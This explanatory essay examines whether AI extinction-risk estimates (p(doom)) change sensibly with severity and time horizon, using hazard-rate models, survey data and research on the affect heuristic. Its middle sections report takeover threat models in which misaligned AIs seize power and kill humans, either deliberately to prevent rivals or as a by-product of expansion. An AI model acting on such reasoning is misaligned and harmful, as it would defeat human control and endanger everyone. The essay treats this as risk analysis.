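# Testing whether AI risk estimates respond to severity and time horizon, and what it means when they do not

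## What the test is and the ideas it rests on

To test whether a risk estimate is sensitive to severity and time horizon, a researcher asks for the probability of a disaster several times, making the disaster worse or the period longer each time, and checks whether the answers change. The test is a way to examine a probability that nobody will ever be able to compare with an outcome. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers, executives and survey respondents now estimate the chance that AI will end humanity, and critics suspect that some of these estimates are expressions of worry rather than forecasts.

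Suppose a survey asks a respondent how likely AI is to cause human extinction within ten years and within a century, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, here a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, over the same two periods. She answers 10% to all four questions. Answers that stay the same when the severity or the time horizon (the period the question covers) changes are called flat, and the general pattern is called insensitivity.

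Her four answers are hard to believe together. Every extinction within ten years is also an extinction within a century, and every extinction kills at least a tenth of humanity. The questions about longer periods or less severe outcomes therefore cover more possibilities, yet she gives them no extra probability. Her answers imply no chance that AI kills a billion people without causing extinction, and no chance that it causes extinction after the first ten years but within the century. If the annual risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would grow to about 65% over a century. She may have answered all four questions from the same general sense of alarm.

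That conclusion may be wrong. She may believe that all the risk comes from one event, the arrival of an AI far more capable than people. She may also believe that this will happen within the decade and that the AI will then either kill everyone or pose no further threat. Given those beliefs, 10% is the correct answer to all four questions. Few people believe all of this, but parts of it are common among those who worry most about AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, rates the risk from current models as low but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Another possibility is that the respondent rounds to the nearest ten, so that 6% and 14% both become 10%.

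### The numbers in public debate

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported, and many readers learned for the first time that AI researchers had been sharing such estimates for years. Researchers call these estimates p(doom), short for the probability of doom. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

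Some writers have repeated AI risk estimates but changed the time horizon or severity. Hubinger gave a 10% chance "within the next decade". The summary at the head of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", and Shendruk's critique of the figure, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), changed it to "by 2030". Both kept the 10%, although the period had shrunk from ten years to about four. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restates as a 25% chance of human extinction. These are writers' errors, not forecasters giving the same probability for different questions. But anyone who compares published estimates without checking the original wording will find an insensitivity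 to severity and time horizon that did not come from the forecasters.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, has given similar estimates for AI risks that differ in severity or time horizon. In 2023 he gave AI about a 10% chance of bringing catastrophic consequences, and he now puts the chance of extinction within the next few decades at 10% to 20%, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). When the BBC asked him about a chance above 10% of extinction, possibly within a decade, he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to give a sensible one, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. These answers are not a test, however, because he gave them years apart and the last question asked him to judge someone else's figure.

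Hinton told the Guardian, in the interview that 凤凰网 summarised, that he was not making a prediction with the number. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, much as one might warn a passenger that a car has a 10% chance of rolling over. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had dismissed the estimate, saying "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'*, 2026).

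### Probability as a degree of belief

A statement such as "10% within a decade" reports a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is given what she knows. Probability can also mean a frequency, which people can count. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* illustrates the difference with John Graunt, a London merchant who worked through parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could redo the calculation. No such records exist for human extinction, and *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on existential risk and growth, finds no historical precedent or close analogy from which to infer the probability.

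We can still come to trust a forecaster's degrees of belief if she states many of them and events bear them out. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built his forecasting research on making precise forecasts with deadlines and waiting for the outcomes. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast that all humans will die. If extinction does not happen, a respondent who said 10% can reply that she gave survival 90%, and if it does, nobody will be left to check her forecast.

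A good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster estimates very small risks accurately. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with two hypothetical forecasters. One always states the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she rates a one-in-a-million event ten thousand times too high. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the better forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of outscoring the other under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, another standard measure of accuracy. No one will ever make that many forecasts, so an excellent forecaster can exaggerate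 very small risks without anyone noticing.

Some indirect checks remain. Organisers of forecasting tournaments can reward people for predicting one another's estimates, and Harford notes that we may learn something about larger AI disasters from smaller ones, which people can observe. Researchers can also check whether a person's own answers fit together. Under the theory of subjective probability, the answers need only be coherent, meaning consistent with one another, and researchers can examine that for any respondent without waiting for the outcome. This check can expose certain faults, but it can't show that the answers are accurate, because a coherent set of answers can still be badly wrong.

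### Nested events and the two ratios

Coherence is easiest to check on nested events, where one event includes the other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a paper about AI forecasting systems, gives the example of a candidate winning an election by at least 1% of the vote or by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the larger margin can't be more probable. A forecaster who gives it a higher probability has made a mistake, regardless of the election result.

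Extinction is a subset of catastrophe only if the catastrophe question sets a minimum death toll and no maximum. In the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a catastrophe meant more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Existential catastrophe, a third term that often appears in surveys, covers extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People could lose control without dying in large numbers. One scenario in the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* has humans gradually cede control to machines until they can no longer shape their future. A respondent may therefore consistently give existential catastrophe a higher probability than catastrophe as the tournament defined it.

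Two ratios describe how far a person's answers move:

- The severity ratio is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of catastrophe, from the same cause and over the same period. For nested events it equals the chance that a catastrophe, if one happens, goes all the way to extinction.
- The horizon ratio is the probability over the short period divided by the probability over the long one. It equals the chance that the event, if it happens at all in the long period, happens in the early part.

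Coherent answers give ratios between 0 and 1, so a ratio above 1 is an error. Both of the four-question respondent's ratios are exactly 1, which means she is certain that any AI catastrophe would be an extinction and that any extinction this century would come in its first ten years.

In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The experts gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. A group of leading AI models answered a similar question that September and gave 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%. The horizon ratio, which is the 2030 estimate divided by the 2100 estimate, is about 0.06 for the experts and 0.04 for the models. These are group figures, so some individual experts may have given the same number for all three dates.

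A flat respondent, whose estimates have a ratio of 1, breaks no rule of probability, so a researcher can object only to what her answers imply about the world. To do that, the researcher needs an independent view of how large the ratios should be.

### Feeling, hunch and scope

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and when they reposted their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that p(doom) launders "vague intuitions and fears". The test bears on fears but not on intuitions. An intuition, or hunch, is a judgment whose steps a person cannot spell out, but it can still respond to the question. For example, an engineer may have a hunch that a bridge has a 1% chance of failing this year and a 20% chance of failing within thirty years. When Hinton told CNN that people who estimate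 such probabilities are giving "their gut feeling", he probably meant a hunch.

Fear is a form of affect, the quick feeling of good or bad that comes with thinking of something. People use the affect heuristic when they judge how risky or likely something is by consulting that feeling. They answer an easier question (how worried am I?) in place of a harder one (how likely is it?), which is called attribute substitution. This could produce estimates that barely change with severity or time horizon, because feelings tend to respond weakly to quantity. The general term for this weakness is scope insensitivity, which means that a judgment fails to respond to the size of what is judged, such as the number of deaths or the length of a period. Economists encountered it when they asked people how much they would pay to protect a public good, and the scope test they used to check for it is a model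 for the tests of probabilities.

### One person or several groups

The invented respondent answered all four questions, so hers is a within-subject comparison. Only this design can show that a particular person's answers are incoherent or flat. But because she sees the questions together, she may notice that a century is longer than a decade and raise her answer for that reason alone, or she may repeat her first number to look consistent.

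In a between-subject comparison, the researcher randomly divides people into four groups and asks each group one question. Nobody can adjust one answer to fit another, so the results show how people respond to a question asked on its own, as a journalist's question usually is. If the group asked about extinction gives a higher average estimate than the group asked about catastrophe, their answers are jointly incoherent, but the researcher cannot identify any one person who made the error.

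### The inference in steps

The argument from flat answers to feeling has five steps, and each can fail.

1. The answers are flat. With a published estimate there may be nothing to examine, since the speaker answered one question and never heard the other three. In a survey, rounding can hide real differences, and two questions can have the same median even though many individuals gave them different answers.
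2. A reasoned forecast would not be flat. This is true on most views of AI risk and false on the view that one event within the decade settles everything. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that "most people could die". Even a forecast as grim as that leaves space between catastrophe and extinction.
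3. Feeling would make the answers flat. It would if extinction and catastrophe evoke about the same dread. If extinction evokes more, people who rely on the affect heuristic should rate it as more probable than catastrophe, and the result is a reversed order instead of a flat one.
4. Other causes are unlikely. Rounding, a wish to look consistent and a misread question can all flatten answers. So can a speaker who uses 10% as a conventional way of saying "serious", which is close to how Hinton explains his own figure. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to the cause of AI safety. None of these requires that the speaker consulted her dread.
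5. Therefore feeling drove the answers. How strongly this follows depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable flat answers are if feeling produced them than if something else did. The conclusion also concerns only how the respondent arrived at her number. Someone who has spent years working on these systems may be frightened because of what she knows, and her 10% could then come straight from her fear and still be a fair estimate for one of the four questions.

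## Working out how much the probabilities should differ

How much a person's probabilities should differ across severities and time horizons depends on what she believes about the risk, so no single ratio between them is right for everyone. A researcher can calculate the ratios that different beliefs imply, then ask whether a respondent with flat answers holds beliefs that would justify them.

### A risk that stays the same every year

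The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Asteroid impacts come close to this, since next year is about as dangerous as this one. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of getting through T years without the event is exp(−hT), so the chance that the event happens within T years is:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

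Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% per century. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving 100 years, so with a constant annual hazard rate h, exp(−100h) = 0.9 and h is about 0.00105 per year. The risk over ten years is about 1.05%.

Now suppose she says 10% per decade. Humanity then survives each decade with probability 0.9 and all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so her estimate implies a risk of about 65% for the century. Multiplying 10% by ten would give 100%, which is too high because the risk in each decade applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones.

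Under a constant hazard rate, the horizon ratio of a decade to a century is close to 0.1 for small risks. It rises slowly as the risk grows, to 0.13 when the risk for the century is 50% and to 0.23 when it is 90%. A ratio of 0.9 would require a risk of about 90% in the first decade alone. Answering 10% for both periods is therefore inconsistent with a constant hazard rate.

That objection to flat answers about AI is weak, because people who worry about AI rarely think the hazard rate is constant. Most expect the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet.

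### A risk that comes with a more powerful AI

We can model this belief by splitting the risk in two. Let F(T) be the chance that somebody builds an AI powerful enough to cause the disaster within T years, and let d be the chance that the disaster follows if they do. Then:

P(T) = F(T) × d

Suppose someone thinks such an AI would have a 20% chance of causing the disaster. If she gives it an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and a 98% chance within a century, her answers should be 16% and 19.6%. Many people would round both to 20%, and her answers would then seem not to respond to the time horizon even though she reasoned correctly. If she gives it only a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, her answers should be 4% and 19.6%.

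When we divide the 10-year answer by the 100-year answer, d cancels out and leaves F(10) divided by F(100). This horizon ratio depends on when she expects the AI to arrive, not on how dangerous she thinks it will be. Someone who thinks powerful AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone should have the same horizon ratio as someone who thinks the chance is 90%, if they agree about the timing.

The choice of model also affects how a published figure extends to a longer period. Hubinger's estimate was a little over 10% within the next decade. A constant hazard rate of 10% per decade would give 65% over a century. The arrival model, with an 80% chance that the AI arrives within the decade, would give about 12%. A critic who extrapolates his figure to a century without asking when he expects the AI to arrive could be wrong by a factor of five.

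The formula assumes that d is the same whenever the AI arrives and that the disaster follows immediately. But many people think an early arrival is more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, when it would be 30% likely to cause the disaster, and a 48% chance of arriving later in the century, when it would be 10% likely to do so. The probability of disaster is then 15% within ten years and 19.8% by the end of the century, a horizon ratio of 0.76. With the same d throughout, the ratio would be 0.51. A delay between arrival and disaster lowers the ratio. If the disaster takes five years to unfold, for example, the ten-year answer should use F(5) instead of F(10).

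### A danger that passes

Some people think the hazard rate will be high while humanity learns to control powerful AI, and much lower afterward if we get through that dangerous period. If the rate is 2% per year for ten years and 0.01% per year after that, the risk is 18.1% over ten years and 18.9% over a century. If the dangerous period lasts thirty years, the risk over ten years is still 18.1%, but the risk over a century rises to about 45%. Estimates for the two horizons should be nearly the same only if the dangerous period begins and ends within the shorter one.

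| What the person believes | Ten years | A century | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, 10% per century | 1.05% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Constant risk, 10% per decade | 10% | 65% | 0.15 |
| Powerful AI, 20% likely to arrive within ten years | 4% | 19.6% | 0.20 |
| Powerful AI, 80% likely to arrive within ten years | 16% | 19.6% | 0.82 |
| Dangerous period of thirty years | 18.1% | 45% | 0.40 |
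| Dangerous period of ten years | 18.1% | 18.9% | 0.96 |

These beliefs also imply different estimates after ten quiet years. Someone who believes in a constant hazard rate should give the same estimate for the next decade as for the last. Someone who believes in the arrival model should base her estimate on whether the AI has arrived. If it has, and nothing terrible followed, her estimate should be close to zero. If it has not, she should be about as worried as before. In the example with an 80% chance of early arrival, she would still give the AI a 90% chance of arriving in the remaining ninety years, so her estimate would be 18%.

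### What the timelines of two groups imply

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, most of them leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The organisers also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

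We can use the two dates to sketch F for a typical respondent. A lognormal curve, which allows for long delays, passes through both dates and gives AGI a 67% chance of arriving by 2036, 93% by 2050 and over 99% by 2100. If all the risk comes from AGI and follows soon after it arrives, an estimate of 25% by 2100 implies about 6% by 2030, 17% by 2036 and 23% by 2050.

These leaders should therefore give nearly the same answer for 2050 as for 2100, and this would not be a sign of emotion. Their answer for 2030 should be different. The organisers asked about risk by 2100 but not by earlier dates, so another survey would have to check these predictions. The curve joins the medians of different questions and may not describe any one respondent. AGI as the organisers defined it might also take years to become capable of overpowering humanity, in which case the estimates for earlier dates should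 be lower.

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). Timing alone can hardly explain this. No respondent put the 50% date for AGI later than 2045, so nearly all of them must think AGI is very likely by 2100. Those who expect it early probably also think it will be more dangerous, perhaps because there will be less time to prepare. Since the organisers invited people who already work on existential risk, the median is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

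*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 forecasting project run as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics took part. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse of the population or the economy that lasts at least a million years.

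The worried group and the sceptics gave similar chances, 88% and 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains that require thinking. With these figures, the arrival formula gives a d of about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. But many sceptics thought that such an AI would not yet put humanity in danger when it arrived. They expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies or governments might not deploy the AI widely. Asked in which year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

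One sceptic said that his view of existential risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The group's estimates also differ substantially by period. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The table gives the median estimate for each period, with the implied annual hazard rate in brackets.

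| Group | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 35% (0.56%) | 3% (0.05%) | 1% (0.002%) |
| Sceptics | 7.6% (0.10%) | 12% (0.14%) | 20% (0.03%) |

The worried group's hazard rate falls more than tenfold after 2100, as we would expect from people who believe in a dangerous period. The sceptics' hazard rate stays near one in a thousand per year for almost two centuries before declining. Adding up the periods gives an estimate for the whole thousand years. The horizon ratio, which is the estimate up to 2100 divided by this total, is 0.90 for the worried group and 0.19 for the sceptics.

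These figures are rough because medians of separate questions need not add up. The sceptics' three estimates sum to about 40%, but their median probability that none of these outcomes would happen was 70%, which leaves 30%. With 30% as the total, their horizon ratio would be 0.25. The forecasts also date from the weeks after GPT-4's release, but the institute's 2026 expert panel still expected most of the century's risk to come after 2050.

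A respondent can reason well and have either a high or a low horizon ratio. If her answers for the years 2100 and 3000 are almost the same, she may simply agree with the worried group.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The severity ratio follows from the rule for nested events:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

A respondent might think some kinds of catastrophe are more likely than others to end in extinction, so her severity ratio is an average over the different kinds. Suppose she gives a 6% chance to an AI takeover that kills at least a tenth of humanity and thinks 70% of such takeovers would end in extinction. She also gives a 4% chance to a catastrophe that people cause with the help of AI, for example by designing a virus, and thinks 5% of these would end in extinction. Her probability of catastrophe is 10% and her probability of extinction is 4.4%,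 so her severity ratio is 0.44.

The case for a high ratio is that an AI would probably have to act against the resistance of governments and armies to kill 800 million people. It would then face a weaker opponent and have a reason to continue, because survivors could fight back or build a rival. One of the moderators in the adversarial collaboration similarly argued to the sceptics that since humans had built one highly capable agent, they could build others that would compete with it, so it might be rational for the agent to eliminate humans quickly.

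Extinction might also follow even if the AIs had no wish to kill people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers misaligned AIs (AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions) that have seized all power and have no reason to keep people alive. He expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth that boils the oceans or dismantles the biosphere for materials. John Clark Levin argued in reply that humans would fight back and that the outcome would probably be either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If so, few disasters would fall between the two, and the severity ratio would be close to 1.

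Greenblatt thinks extinction is only about 25% likely if AIs take over. Even misaligned AIs might care slightly about humans, or expect a reward from someone else for sparing them. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least this small motivation to spare people, though it might not be enough if they were impatient or competing with one another.

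Redwood Research's numbers also let us estimate a severity ratio for takeovers. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die on average. In the 75% of takeovers that do not end in extinction, about 35% of people die on average. He does not give the chance that a takeover kills more than a tenth of humanity, but we can find its limits:

- If every takeover killed more than a tenth, the severity ratio would be 0.25.
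- To make such catastrophes as rare as possible, assume that each takeover without extinction kills either nearly everyone or exactly a tenth. About 28% of them must then kill nearly everyone to produce an average of 35%. Catastrophes happen in about 46% of all takeovers, and the severity ratio is 0.55.

His estimates therefore imply a ratio between 0.25 and 0.55, not counting disasters that people cause with AI. He includes extinctions that happen up to 300 years after the takeover. A question that ends in 2100 would leave out some of these extinctions and produce a lower ratio.

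Greenblatt's account also weakens the claim that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone else. He expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because it would be harder for them to win otherwise. A failed takeover could also kill many people. A large death toll may therefore mean that the AI was barely strong enough to win, or too weak to. But survivors would pose a greater threat to a weaker AI that did win, which would give it a reason to kill them too.

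Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also argued that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, because small groups live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. One participant, whom the organisers call Blake, compared this to the way people kill the cockroaches in their homes, though no society has tried to find and kill every cockroach. Another, called Flint, suggested that an AI in a hurry to gather resources would do better to leave Earth, since almost all resources are elsewhere.

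Blake also thought that AI would play some part in almost any huge disaster this century, apart from an asteroid impact. Terrorists might use it to design a virus, or it might upset the balance of power and lead to a nuclear war. He put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least 60% of humanity within five years at 1.5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.2%, a ratio of about 0.13. The people behind such disasters would not normally be trying to kill everyone, and would not have the means.

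Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the probability of several mutually exclusive outcomes by 2100. Adding the worried group's medians gives 15.5% for extinction through AI and 5% for a population fall of more than half without extinction. The sceptics' medians are about 0.05% and 1%. The severity ratios are therefore about 0.76 for the worried group and 0.05 for the sceptics, so even the worried group gave some probability to a catastrophe that humanity survives. Both ratios would be lower if a catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity instead of half, because more disasters would count.

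Severity and time horizon can also interact. Blake pointed out that an AI that cannot die need not hurry and could, for instance, slowly sterilise humanity. Someone who expects extinction to happen slowly should have a lower severity ratio for the next ten years than for the century, even if she is sure that the AI would eventually drive humanity extinct.

### A forecaster who separates the outcomes

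Christiano gave separate estimates for several AI outcomes in 2023, because people kept asking him for his probability of "doom" and misreading the reply. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out his figures:

- He gave a 22% chance to an AI takeover. Of this, 15% was for takeovers by systems that people build, and 7% for takeovers by the smarter systems that those systems build in turn.
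- He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. Of this, 11% was for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war.
- He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. This includes the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia.

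Christiano therefore expected that most people would die in about half of takeovers, and in 43% of all the futures he counted as irreversibly bad. These figures show that someone who takes the risk very seriously can give quite different probabilities to outcomes that others group together as "doom". They are not severity ratios as defined earlier, because he did not estimate the probability of extinction or of the death of a tenth of humanity. His estimates were also very rough. He told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another.

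His ten-year period begins when somebody builds powerful AI, so his 20% and 46% are closer to d than to P(T). If we give such an AI a 50% chance of arriving within the next ten years, his 46% becomes at most 23% for that decade, and a journalist who reported a 46% chance of doom "within ten years" would be at least doubling the estimate.

Greenblatt also separates the outcomes, writing in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration that extinction seemed to him perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI. He added that the project's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeover risk he had in mind, since he expected the economy to grow and some humans to survive in most takeovers. If one survey had asked him about extinction and another about existential catastrophe in a sense wide enough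 to include such takeovers, his answers should have differed about fivefold.

### Questions that reveal the model behind a flat answer

If a respondent gives 10% for every question, a researcher can ask her about the beliefs that would justify it:

1. What is the chance that somebody will build an AI capable of this disaster within ten years? Within a century? If the two answers are far apart, her probabilities of disaster should be too.
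2. If somebody builds it, what is the chance that the disaster follows? Does this depend on how soon they build it? The researcher can multiply her answers together and compare the result with her 10%.
3. Suppose every country agreed to a ban and nobody could build such an AI before 2050. What would the risk be for the next ten years? If her risk depends on the AI's arrival, this answer should fall almost to zero.
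4. Suppose ten years have passed without a disaster. What is the risk for the following ten years if the AI has arrived, and if it has not?
5. How could AI come to kill a tenth of humanity? For each way she mentions, how likely is it that everyone would die? The average, weighted by how likely she thinks each way is, should equal her severity ratio.

Suppose she says that such an AI has a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, a 95% chance of arriving within a century, and an 11% chance of causing extinction if it arrives. Her answers should be 9.9% and 10.5%, so 10% for both is a sensible summary. But if she says it has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, a 95% chance of arriving within a century, and a 15% chance of causing extinction if it arrives, her answers should be 4.5% and 14%. Answering 10% for both would then contradict her own beliefs, and the researcher can show her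 the calculation and ask which number she wants to change.

Rosenberg and colleagues similarly asked participants for the probability of an existential catastrophe, the probability of some earlier event, and the probability of the catastrophe if that event happened. Occasionally the answers were inconsistent. For example, someone might give a 1% chance of catastrophe overall, but a 10% chance of the earlier event and a 50% chance of catastrophe if that event happened, which together imply at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The organisers asked these participants to revise their forecasts. Afterwards, only 6 of 647 sets of answers were still inconsistent or came from people who declined to revise them.

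A set of answers that fits is harder to interpret. A person who has just said 10% four times may choose a timeline to justify it, without having thought about timing before. The researcher can make this less likely by asking when the AI will arrive, and how dangerous it would be, before asking for any probability of disaster. Question 3 is also difficult to answer with an improvised model. A respondent who believes the risk depends on the AI's arrival has to give up her 10% for the next ten years when the arrival moves to 2050.

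## Stating what a feeling-driven answer would look like

Beliefs about timing and danger can justify either flat or widely spaced answers, so a researcher who finds flat ones has to ask what else could produce them. Critics of AI risk estimates usually suspect dread. Psychologists have offered several accounts of how feelings affect judgments of risk, and dread would flatten a set of probabilities under some of them but not others.

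### From dread to a number

In the 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic found that the dread a hazard evokes strongly influences how risky the public thinks it is. Researchers also noticed that people who rate a technology as risky tend to rate it as less beneficial. Yet risk and benefit should, if anything, go together, because society has little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues proposed the affect heuristic as an explanation. Under this heuristic, a person surveyed about nuclear power uses her feeling about it to answer questions about both its risks and its benefits.

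If that is right, telling people only about the risks should change what they think of the benefits. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated Finucane's experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale, read a text about either the risks or the benefits, and rated them again. Those who read that the risks were high lowered their benefit ratings by about 1 point, and those who read that the risks were low raised their benefit ratings by about 0.7. Those who read that the benefits were high lowered their risk ratings by about 0.6. Reading that the benefits were low did not raise the risk ratings, contrary to the prediction.

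The experiment measured ratings, not probabilities, and it does not show that feeling links the two ratings. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor Finucane's team showed this, and participants may simply take "risky" to mean "bad".

Attribute substitution, or answering an easier question in place of a hard one, is a more general account. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick argued in 2002 that it happens when people can't readily answer the hard question, the answer to a related one comes to mind at once, and they don't notice the swap. When the question is the probability of extinction from AI, the first condition holds for nearly everyone and the second for anyone who is frightened of AI. The third is less likely to hold in a within-subject comparison, where the same person answers more than one version of the question. The respondent must also turn the strength of her feeling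 into a percentage, and she has no rule for deciding whether "very frightened" means 5% or 50%.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposes that feelings can affect behaviour without depending on probability at all. It distinguishes anticipatory emotions, such as the fear a person has now when she thinks about a risk, from anticipated emotions, which she expects to have later if things go badly. Fear often diverges from a person's own assessment of the risk, and when it does, the fear often drives her behaviour. A nervous flyer may know that a crash is extremely unlikely and still refuse to board. She might refuse a one-hour flight and a ten-hour flight alike, even though her estimate of the danger changes sensibly between them.

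The affect heuristic predicts that stated probabilities will stay flat as severity and time horizon change. Risk as feelings predicts that emotional reactions will stay flat, but it allows the stated probabilities to vary as they should. A critic who cites research on emotion to dismiss a p(doom) therefore needs the affect heuristic to apply to that particular number.

### Why a feeling might ignore size

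According to the affect heuristic, people consult a feeling, but that doesn't explain why the feeling should be the same for a small disaster and a large one. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) propose that when people think about a large set of things, they picture a typical member and respond to that. In one survey, researchers asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Some people read that 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000 or 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that each group pictured something like one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that this image determined how much they would pay.

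They call this extension neglect and find it in other judgments too. People who watched unpleasant films or held a hand in cold water later judged the experience by a typical moment and gave little weight to how long it had lasted. Images might also make people insensitive to probabilities. According to *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting* (2020), a 0% chance of a car crash brings to mind a safe car and any higher chance brings to mind a crash, so chances of 10% and 20% produce much the same picture.

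Applied to AI, this idea implies that "AI kills everyone by 2036" and "AI kills everyone by 2100" call up the same image and the same feeling. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might call up a similar image, or a milder one if extinction feels worse to people. The experiments on duration are only a loose match, because a longer episode of pain contains more pain, whereas a longer forecast period gives the disaster more time to happen without making it any worse.

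Extension neglect is also rarely complete. People respond to size if something draws their attention to it and they can tell whether it is large, which is easier when they see several sizes together. But they then tend to add the effect of size where they should multiply. Kahneman and Ritov told people that a species' population had fallen, varying the species and the percentage decline. The appeal of the species and the size of the decline each raised people's ratings of the problem's importance, and the two effects were additive.

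Probabilities do not generally combine this way. Suppose a respondent gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance within ten years and 20% within a century, and gives extinction 12% within a century. If the severity ratio is the same for both periods, her ten-year answer for extinction should be 6%. If she instead subtracts ten points for the shorter period, as she did for catastrophe, she will say 2%. She could also have good reason to go below 6% if she expects extinction to come slowly, so the researcher would need to ask her about that.

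If stated probabilities express a general attitude to a hazard, they should also agree closely with other expressions of that attitude. Kahneman and Ritov asked 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum about 37 public issues, mostly environmental. Each visitor used one of four measures: willingness to pay, political support, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The measures ranked the issues in much the same order, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87, almost as high as the reliability of each measure. Probabilities of extinction might likewise rank hazards in much the same order as ratings of worry. But reasoning could produce the same agreement, because it is reasonable to worry more about hazards that seem more likely.

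Some answers that draw on strong feelings do respond to severity. In a study of lawsuits against companies, people were equally outraged by a company's behaviour whether the harm was mild or severe, but wanted a heavier punishment when the harm was severe. The study doesn't show whether estimates of likelihood would change with severity, as punishments did, or stay the same, as outrage did.

### Kisses, shocks and pandas

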